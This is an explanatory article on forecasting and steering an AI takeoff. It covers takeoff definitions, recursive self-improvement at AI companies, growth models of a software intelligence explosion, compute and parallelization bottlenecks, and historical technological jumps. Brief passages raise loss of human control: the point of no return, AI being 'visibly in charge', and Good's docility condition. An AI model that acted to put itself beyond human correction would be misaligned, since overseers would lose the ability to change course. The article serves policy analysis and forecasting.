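# Predicting and Steering AI Takeoff, and the Ethics of Intervening

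## What it means to predict or steer an AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The period could be short, because AI systems can learn to build better AI, and each improved system can help build the next. The idea is about sixty years old, but it became a practical concern in 2025 and 2026, when the leading AI companies began to hand large parts of their research to the systems they sell.

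Predicting an AI takeoff means saying in advance when it will happen and what course it will follow, while steering one means deliberately changing that course. Both are harder to discuss than they look, partly because people use "takeoff" to mean several different things, and partly because each activity interferes with the other.

### Start, speed and continuity

Arguments about takeoff tend to conflate three questions: when it will start (what forecasters call timelines), how long it will last (speed), and whether progress will stay on a curve that earlier progress would have suggested (continuity).

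A forecaster can expect takeoff to start early but proceed slowly. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests that many people who worry little about extinction from AI now expect an early start and a very slow takeoff, with artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely, AI that can do almost everything a person can) arriving within a few years but taking a long time to transform the physical world. Forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. If two forecasters expect the same course of events, the one who sets a lower bar for AGI will predict an earlier start and a longer takeoff.

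Speed and continuity are easier to confuse, since many writers say "slow" when they mean "smooth". To see the difference, suppose an index of AI ability stands at 1, human level is 8, and 64 is far beyond human level. In one world, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In another, every doubling takes 32 months, except that a surprise invention quadruples the index overnight just as it reaches human level.

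| Rise in the index | Months, accelerating world | Months, world with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 to 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 to 8 (human level) | 8 | 32 |
| 8 to 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 16 to 32 | 2 | 0 |
| 32 to 64 (far beyond) | 1 | 32 |
| Whole takeoff, 8 to 64 | 7 | 32 |

Takeoff is much faster in the accelerating world, taking seven months rather than nearly three years, and it is also continuous. Anyone who had noticed the halving by the time the index reached 8 could have predicted the rest of the curve. The researcher Katja Grace measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. By that measure, the jump in the other world is equivalent to 64 months of progress.

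Whether a takeoff counts as continuous depends on which stretch of the past the forecaster extrapolates from. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of how writers use the term, notes that someone who extrapolated the technological progress of the 1700s into the 1800s would have missed the industrial revolution. Similarly, an observer of the accelerating world who had recorded only the first doubling, and expected every later one to take 32 months, would have been shocked by a smooth takeoff.

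### Yardsticks

Timing a takeoff requires defining its start, its end and what to measure in between. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from the first system of roughly human level to one that vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Both end points are hard to define. The writer Tobias Baumann objects that AI will probably pass people in some domains long before others, so there is no single moment when it reaches "human level". He would rather track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises.

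The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by the growth of world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if no four-year doubling comes first. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, well above anything in the record of world growth. People who doubt that growth will ever reach a very high level, with a suggested threshold of about 30 percent in one year, hold what the survey calls the "no takeoff" view.

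Planned Obsolescence prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. If AI automated all the intellectual work of the scientists who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, how many years of progress, at the average human pace of the past 20 years, would those fields make in each calendar year? On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely moves, then delivers centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. On the slow view, AI also has to automate chip factories and the rest of its physical supply chain, which spreads the change over several years. Many sceptics expect AI to make research modestly faster, or merely to keep it from stagnating.

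These measures can classify the same events differently. If AI goes from human level to vastly beyond it in six months, inside data centres, the takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's measure. If new factories then follow so quickly that output doubles within a year, with no four-year doubling beforehand, it is fast by Christiano's. If construction, regulation and clinical trials stretch the economic effects over a decade, it is slow by Christiano's. And if growth never passes 30 percent, it counts as "no takeoff", even though superintelligence exists. A dispute over speed may therefore be about AI or about how long it takes to build a factory, and a forecast is of little use until its author has said which of these it concerns.

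### The loop

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of why a takeoff might be quick. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes in *The Singularity*. Designing machines is one of those activities. If people build a machine that is better at it than they are, that machine can design one better than any that people could design, and therefore better than itself. The successor can do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In the version that Gizmodo reprinted, his sentence about the last invention also requires the machine to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations omit.

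Prediction and steering were thus linked from the beginning. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good held that human survival depended on building the machine early, and declined to guess what principles later machines would devise. His forecast that the machine would be built by 2000 was wrong, but his argument that machines would design better machines does not depend on the date. It does assume, as Chalmers points out, that the intelligence of different systems can be compared at all and that each machine in the sequence does what it is capable of. Each machine must also be able to make the improvement it attempts, and improvements may get harder to find.

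Good imagined a loop that would begin once a machine surpassed everyone, but at today's AI companies it began earlier, when AI could do only part of the work. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reports that Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase was more than 80 percent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. People still chose most of the goals. Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company had not yet achieved. People ordinarily use the term more broadly, for anything from AI that helps people build better AI to AI that does the whole job.

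*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the current feedback loop, in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce that produces still better systems. It defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress happening in months or less. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

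Several things slow a takeoff. Easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power, training needs data, and some tasks are hard to automate. A long training run takes months however clever the researchers are. Speeding up one stage also shifts the bottleneck to the next. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. The growth equations in mathematical models of takeoff are meant to determine whether the workforce grows fast enough to overcome these constraints.

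The loop already has a measurable effect, though its size is uncertain. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some academics distrust the whole framing. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train" in remarks that Scientific American quoted. Still, a person who is sceptical of an explosion can accept that progress has accelerated, because a doubled pace falls well short of an explosion.

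### Milestones on the way

Because "human level" is vague, forecasters have begun to replace it with narrower tests. Two that recur in current debate come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI, though it could still be poor at law or medicine. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

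The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines both milestones by tests that someone could in principle run. The main criterion for a SAR is research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Placed in a present-day AI company with 1 percent of its computing power, a SAR must have taste as good as that of a staff in which every researcher matches the company's best. It must also be able to do all of the company's coding with 5 percent of the computing power. A TED-AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. Takeoff speed is then measured by the time between milestones. The weakest part is the step from the first test to the second, since the group describes its translation of research ability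 into general ability as very rough.

### Forecasting a path that people can change

A plain forecast states what will happen, while a conditional forecast holds only if someone takes, or does not take, a stated action. Most well-known takeoff forecasts are conditional, even when headlines present them as plain. Chalmers argued in 2010 that superintelligence would arrive within centuries "absent defeaters", which included disasters, a lack of will to build it, and active prevention. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected a SAR at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

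Steering a takeoff can mean trying to change its pace, its direction, or control of the capabilities it produces. Pace is how fast capabilities grow, and Chan and colleagues suggest that regulators consider limits on how far they may rise within a given period. Direction is which capabilities come first. The order matters because AI that can help design a virus does more harm if it arrives before the safeguards against misuse. Governments could influence the order with prizes, tax incentives or grants of computing power. Control concerns who holds the capabilities, and whether courts, legislatures and rival states can still check whoever holds them.

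Changing one of these often changes another. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed policy for slowing research could let a government slow every company except one it favours, so a policy meant to affect pace would also affect control. Anthropic similarly argues that if one company pauses alone, the frontier keeps moving and the pause mainly changes who leads.

Steerability is how far deliberate action can change a takeoff's pace, direction or control, compared with what would have happened otherwise. It depends on who is acting. A company acting alone may barely affect the field's pace, while leading developers in several countries could affect it a great deal if each could verify that the others had slowed down.

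Steerability also makes forecasting hard, because the more people can change the path of a takeoff, the more a forecast has to account for what they will choose. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a SAR next year at 60 percent if nobody slows development, and at 10 percent if governments impose a strict limit. The 50-point gap measures both how steerable the outcome is and how much the overall forecast depends on politics. With no prospect of a limit, the overall chance is 60 percent, and with an even chance of a limit, it is 35 percent. If the two figures were 60 and 58 instead, the forecaster could ignore governments, but governments would have little reason to act.

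A forecast may also influence the choices it depends on. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast together with a call to pause or slow frontier development. If governments had listened, no superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have appeared in 2027, and the forecast would have been useful but never tested. A forecast can also encourage conflict, because a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead from an intelligence explosion has a reason to threaten or attack first. The tension between predicting and steering is explicit in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario with one ending in which developers race and one in which they slow down. *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal, but also expresses the hope of starting a conversation about how to steer.

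Conditional forecasts only partly resolve the difficulty. Governments may be most likely to impose a limit just after a frightening jump in capability. If so, AI would more often have already been advancing fast in futures with a limit, and comparing them with futures without one would understate the limit's effect.

### Pivotal points and the point of no return

Steerability also changes over time. At a pivotal point, a small difference in events or choices has a large and lasting effect on the outcome, though nobody may recognise the point when it comes. Whether takeoff has such points depends partly on whether progress is smooth or comes in sudden jumps, which Christiano and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky dispute. Some people hope to create a pivotal point through a "pivotal act", a single action by one group meant to settle the outcome of the AI transition.

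The point of no return is the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it separately from the moments when AI takes over AI research, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. The distinction is useful because the point of no return could pass while daily life looks normal. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, doubts that it would be one identifiable instant and expects people to lose the ability to change course gradually, which makes it a poor trigger for policy. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their measures before an intelligence explosion begins, because it may be too late to act once it has.

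Different kinds of evidence help answer different questions about takeoff. Mathematical models show which assumptions lead to a fast takeoff, but many of their inputs are guesses, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges about its own. The history of technology gives a base rate for sudden jumps. Measurements and experiments inside AI companies can supply real numbers for the models, at least for the present, and forecasters' past record helps show how far to trust extrapolations from those numbers. For steering, earlier attempts to restrain or redirect a technology are the only cases in which governments and firms faced real consequences, though none of those technologies could help improve itself. War games and modelled policies let people try out choices that nobody has yet had to make, but the results depend partly on the designers' assumptions. Fiction and written scenarios are weak evidence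 about what will happen, but they influence which moments people think they could change. Whether anyone should intervene is a moral question, which evidence about what would happen can inform but not settle.

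## What mathematical models of takeoff predict

In mathematical models of takeoff, better AI speeds up research by adding labour, but each new improvement is harder to find. Most of the models use a central equation that Charles Jones introduced to growth economics in 1995, and apply it to AI software alone, holding the stock of chips fixed. They show that an intelligence explosion is possible, but whether one happens, and how quickly, depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

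### The standard model

Let A be the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let E be the amount of research labour devoted to improving it. The model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

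Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, E^λ / A^β. More labour raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it. If β is 1 and the staff is fixed, the growth rate halves each time the software becomes twice as good. As long as people do the research, keeping the growth rate steady requires hiring more of them.

Full automation changes this by tying E to A. Chan and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. If better software makes AI cheaper to run, then doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If better software makes training more efficient, a company gets more capable AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues must then also assume that the gain in ability is worth a proportional gain in numbers, which they concede may be wrong. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant.

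The automated workforce would be very large from the start. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces) per day. Chan and colleagues equate a researcher's working day with about 500,000 tokens, so this output would match the work of 20 million researchers. Even if that figure is ten times too high, it is still far larger than the thousands of people that the leading companies employ.

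Substituting kA for E gives dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c is another constant, so the growth rate is cA^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Economists usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort.

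The ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of the total research effort that has gone into it. When AI does the research, doubling software quality also doubles the workforce, so if r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Software will eventually approach physical and computational limits, and r will then fall below 1, whatever its value today.

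### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example using averages of historical estimates from three areas of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. After eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months in all, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so what would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

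Because each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Together they take the length of the first doubling divided by 1 − 2^−(λ−β), which here is 19 months. At that point the curve has a vertical asymptote, or singularity, where software quality would be infinite. Modellers expect the equation to stop describing reality before then.

The schedule is very sensitive to λ−β. The table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and β at 1.01, and changes only λ.

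| λ−β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Improvement in software before the pace is tenfold | Months to tenfold pace | Months to asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.39 | 24% shorter | 370 times | 17 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 13% shorter | 100,000 times | 31 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 7% shorter | 10 billion times | 60 | 67 |
| 0 | 1.00 | the same | none suffices | never | never |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 7% longer | none suffices | never | never |

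Lowering r from 1.39 to 1.10 lengthens the time from a year and a half to five years, and lowering it by another 0.1 removes the acceleration. The fourth column also matters, because software may not have that much room to improve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study by Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, assumes that efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and 10 million billion after automation before reaching effective limits. A 370-fold improvement is well below even the low end of that range. A 10-billion-fold improvement may not be available, in which case software would reach its limits before the pace had risen tenfold, even with r above 1.

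The example also starts at full automation but questionably assumes that the first doubling happens at today's pace, when people still direct much of the work. All the durations scale with the length of that first doubling. If replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers cut the first doubling to one month, the pace would rise a further tenfold in less than four months.

The λ value of 1.40 is also odd. Most versions of the model cap λ at 1, because a second team working alongside the first should add at most as much as the first did. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the workforce made progress 2.6 times as fast, which may reflect gaps in the labour data more than how research works. If λ is really 1 and r is still 1.39, β must be about 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 1 and β is still 1.01, progress does not accelerate.

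### Estimates of r

The inputs to the example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. The paper compares how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew, using the number of published papers as a measure of effort. Its central estimates of r are above 1 in all three areas studied. The 90 percent credible intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the last is entirely above 1.

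Those intervals are calculated as if the data were accurate, but the data have problems that wider intervals would not fix. Papers on language do not cover all the research that improved language models. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, depends on "residual connections" inspired by work on image recognition. But counting every paper on image recognition would include too much, since most of them did nothing for language models. For software quality, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress.

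They also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget after 2022. In continuous annual rates, staff grew at 0.85 and spending on compute at 1.3, while the efficiency of training language models improved at 1.1. If compute counts for two thirds of research input and staff for one third, total input grew at about 1.15. That puts r at about 0.96, on the other side of the threshold from the estimate that used the earlier measure.

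It is unclear whether the estimates of r are too high or too low overall. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools and further fine-tuning, and including them could make r higher. Nearly all the estimates concern how efficiently models are trained, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently finished models run.

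### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

The standard model counts only labour, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If the supply of chips is fixed while the number of researchers grows very quickly, many of them will have to wait for computing time.

Ho and Whitfill make a simple correction for this. If two thirds of research input is compute and the compute does not grow, a 1 percent rise in labour increases total input by only a third of a percent. That cuts r to a third and brings all their central estimates below 1. The correction relies on the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which labour can partly make up for missing compute. In reality, labour may substitute for compute more or less easily than the formula assumes.

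Economists measure how easily research labour can replace compute by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder, choosing better experiments and running smaller ones, and the standard condition for an explosion is unchanged. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and extra labour helps only up to a ceiling. That ceiling varies widely. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with σ at about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With labour and compute weighted equally and σ at 0.5, progress could at most double in speed. A bottleneck could therefore prevent indefinite acceleration and still allow a very disruptive burst of progress.

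Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how the mix of compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as the price of compute fell relative to wages. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. An alternative version gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

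The two versions use the same companies and years but disagree because they define the compute input differently. The baseline counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to staff. Companies responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on it, which suggests that compute can replace staff. The alternative counts experiments at close to the size of the latest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even as computation got cheaper. Under this definition, the larger share of spending on compute suggests that companies had to pay the higher price because staff could not replace the experiments.

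Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and the data are too limited to settle the question. There are only 27 observations, and with no direct figures for research compute, they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption is an especially serious problem for the alternative version because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance.

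One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size, so experiments keep pace with researchers. This reply holds if small experiments are informative, but it fails if researchers need to test ideas near the frontier. The same software gains also increase the effective size of frontier models, so the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run stays the same. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

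### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The standard model begins with AI doing all the research, so it leaves out how much research is slowed by tasks that people still have to do. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, with no way to shift effort between them, research would go only ten times as fast. According to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall output.

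Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, argue that such bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion if the range of automated tasks expands fast enough. Their model also includes research outside software. In it, progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive, and the extra economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Like the 19 months in Chan and colleagues' example, this figure depends on complete automation of software research, but the two are not directly comparable because Chan and colleagues' example concerns a loop in software alone.

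In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) drops the assumption of complete automation and asks how fast the range of automated tasks has to expand. He also objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

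Tadepalli therefore separates capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at the automated tasks while people remain the bottleneck on the others. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the weaker of the two limits the feedback loop.

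For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the rate at which the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen (0.92 per year, as a continuous rate) by the growth in research labour (0.86), which gives returns of 1.07. Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. He uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he infers that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend due to bigger computers, he estimates capability returns at 3.45.

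Both figures are above 1, though efficiency's is only slightly above. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges, and 49 percent of them produced an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability, since it reflects the ranges he chose as well as the evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing efficiency's rate of improvement exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than the other five inputs combined.

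In the model, a policy that kept efficiency returns at or below 1 would rule out an explosion no matter how capable AI became. On the central estimate, reducing returns by about 6 percent would be enough. But the 95 percent interval for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the necessary reduction could be anywhere from zero to more than half. The model also leaves out compute for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's alternative version is right, the 49 percent figure is too high.

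### How many researchers can work at once

Even with enough chips and no human bottlenecks, research takes time. The standard equation puts no limit on how much extra labour can shorten that time, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares this with engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of them work usefully at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In AI research, they include systems that coordinate teams of AI agents so that they share results and avoid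 repeating one another's work.

The outcome after automation depends on how fast this technology improves. If it improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that supply grows but faster than AI software improves, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

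Historical estimates of r cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because human research teams never grew fast enough to reach the limit. Trammell himself expects automation to produce an explosion, and explains why AI researchers might work together better than people. New copies of a model begin with the same knowledge and can exchange complete records of their experiments. But identical copies also share blind spots. To measure the effect, he suggests having larger and larger groups of AI agents work for a fixed period on one well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and noting when additional agents stop helping.

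### Generation time

Some steps cannot happen in parallel. For example, an AI system has to exist before it can help build its successor. The time from one system to the next is called the generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that this time largely determines how explosive growth can be.

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, begins by writing the equation as dA/dt = kA^r, where r is the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. That exponent is called p here, because r already stands for the returns to research effort. Both p and r are above 1 when λ exceeds β, but they usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2.

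With a fixed exponent, growth is exponential when p is 1 and has a vertical asymptote when p is even slightly above 1, with nothing in between. Ord shows that this sharp divide comes from the choice of equation. If instead dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential, but A never becomes infinite. Starting from 10, A passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 100 million trillion after three. This equation could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another.

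In general, if dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to grow from its starting level to infinity is the sum of all the small intervals dA/f(A) along the way. Growth has an asymptote only if that sum is finite. For f(A) = A log A the sum is infinite, but raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes it finite.

The equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately, but in reality improvements arrive in rounds. If each round takes three months, only four fit into a year. Each round multiplies A by some finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large those amounts are. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even a minute. An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time per round has to approach zero.

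The generation time also has to approach zero quickly. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite sequence is over in four years. If the rounds instead lasted one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length would have no limit, and there would be no asymptote even with gigantic gains in every round. If the generation time shrinks fast enough, even tiny gains produce an asymptote, as long as they add up without limit.

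Chan and colleagues report that large training runs currently take three months or more. Improving an existing model takes less time, and revising the software tools around it may take only seconds. But Ord expects the gains from such short loops to run out if the underlying model stays the same, so he thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

This weakens the later part of the 17-month example more than the beginning. By the time the pace is ten times its starting value, software quality doubles about every two weeks. If each generation still took three months, quality would have to double almost seven times per generation, making each new AI model about 100 times as good as the last by the mathematical model's measure. Ord's argument doesn't rule that out, but the smooth curve depends heavily on generations getting shorter. Policies that make a company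 wait before using a new model in its research are meant to lengthen them.

In a scenario Ord finds plausible, progress starts on the exponential path set by human research. As AI takes over the research, generations shorten and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then eventually levels off as AI reaches some ceiling. This scenario has no singularity, but that may be little comfort. If AI merely made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

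### What measurements could settle

Companies can measure some of these quantities as they automate, but early measurements will not show how the process ends. Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on the returns at every level of A, including levels that no system has reached, so returns measured over one stretch can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion. For example, METR's rough estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in October 2026 would fit either the early stage of an explosion or a loop that is about to run out of easy gains.

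The choice of scale adds to the difficulty, because AI progress can be speeding up on one reasonable scale but not on another. Ord points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord is particularly wary of METR's time horizon, which could rise to infinity once a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns depends on that measure.

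Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, focus on whether today's feedback loops are strong enough to sustain themselves. They call the threshold self-sustaining acceleration, the point at which AI makes its own progress speed up even when the supply of human researchers and computing power stops growing. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, where each elasticity is the percentage change in one link caused by a 1 percent change in the link before it. If a 1 percent gain in capability makes research 0.8 percent more productive, and each 1 percent of extra productivity adds 0.9 percent to capability, the product is 0.72. The original gain then leads to a further gain of 0.72 percent, which leads to one of about 0.52 percent, and the gains shrink toward zero. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one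 before.

Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They know least about the central link, from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, and gains that help with AI research but with little else. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

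These models are more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a prediction than for making predictions. Expecting an explosion because AI researchers will be cheap and numerous also requires believing that experiments need not get larger as frontier models do, and that the remaining human tasks will disappear quickly. Anyone who thinks scarce compute makes an explosion impossible must believe that labour and compute are complements and will remain so, and even then must allow for a large temporary speed-up. Most of the models start from full automation, so they cannot be used to predict when takeoff will start, and predicting how far it will go requires a figure for the ceiling on A.

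AI companies already have several of the missing numbers. To improve estimates of r, Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, both for a model's initial training and for reinforcement learning. A steady fall in these times would show that the feedback loop was speeding up, and a lower limit would show roughly where the acceleration was likely to stop.

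## Sudden jumps, smooth progress and pivotal points

Growth equations produce smooth curves, however steep, so they cannot show how often real technologies jump ahead of trend, but the history of technology offers some evidence. The frequency of such jumps matters for steering because a sudden jump in AI could give one company or state a lead that nobody could challenge, while gradual progress would leave rivals and governments time to respond. But a takeoff could also have a single pivotal point without any jump, or have no single pivotal point.

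### Jumps in the history of technology

The best-known search for past jumps is the research group AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and her colleagues revised substantially in 2020. They picked a measure for each technology, extended its past trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. In their worked example, a measure has been rising by two units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

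The group examined 38 trends, and 20 of them had at least one jump of more than ten years. Ten events produced jumps that were large (at least 100 years) and robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand well outside it. Twelve trends (32 percent) had at least one such jump.

Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest sudden jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful, which put them some 7,000 years ahead of the trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending short messages, which had previously taken more than a week by ship.

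Both count as jumps only on some measures. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). It is also unclear whether the first nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power for the money.

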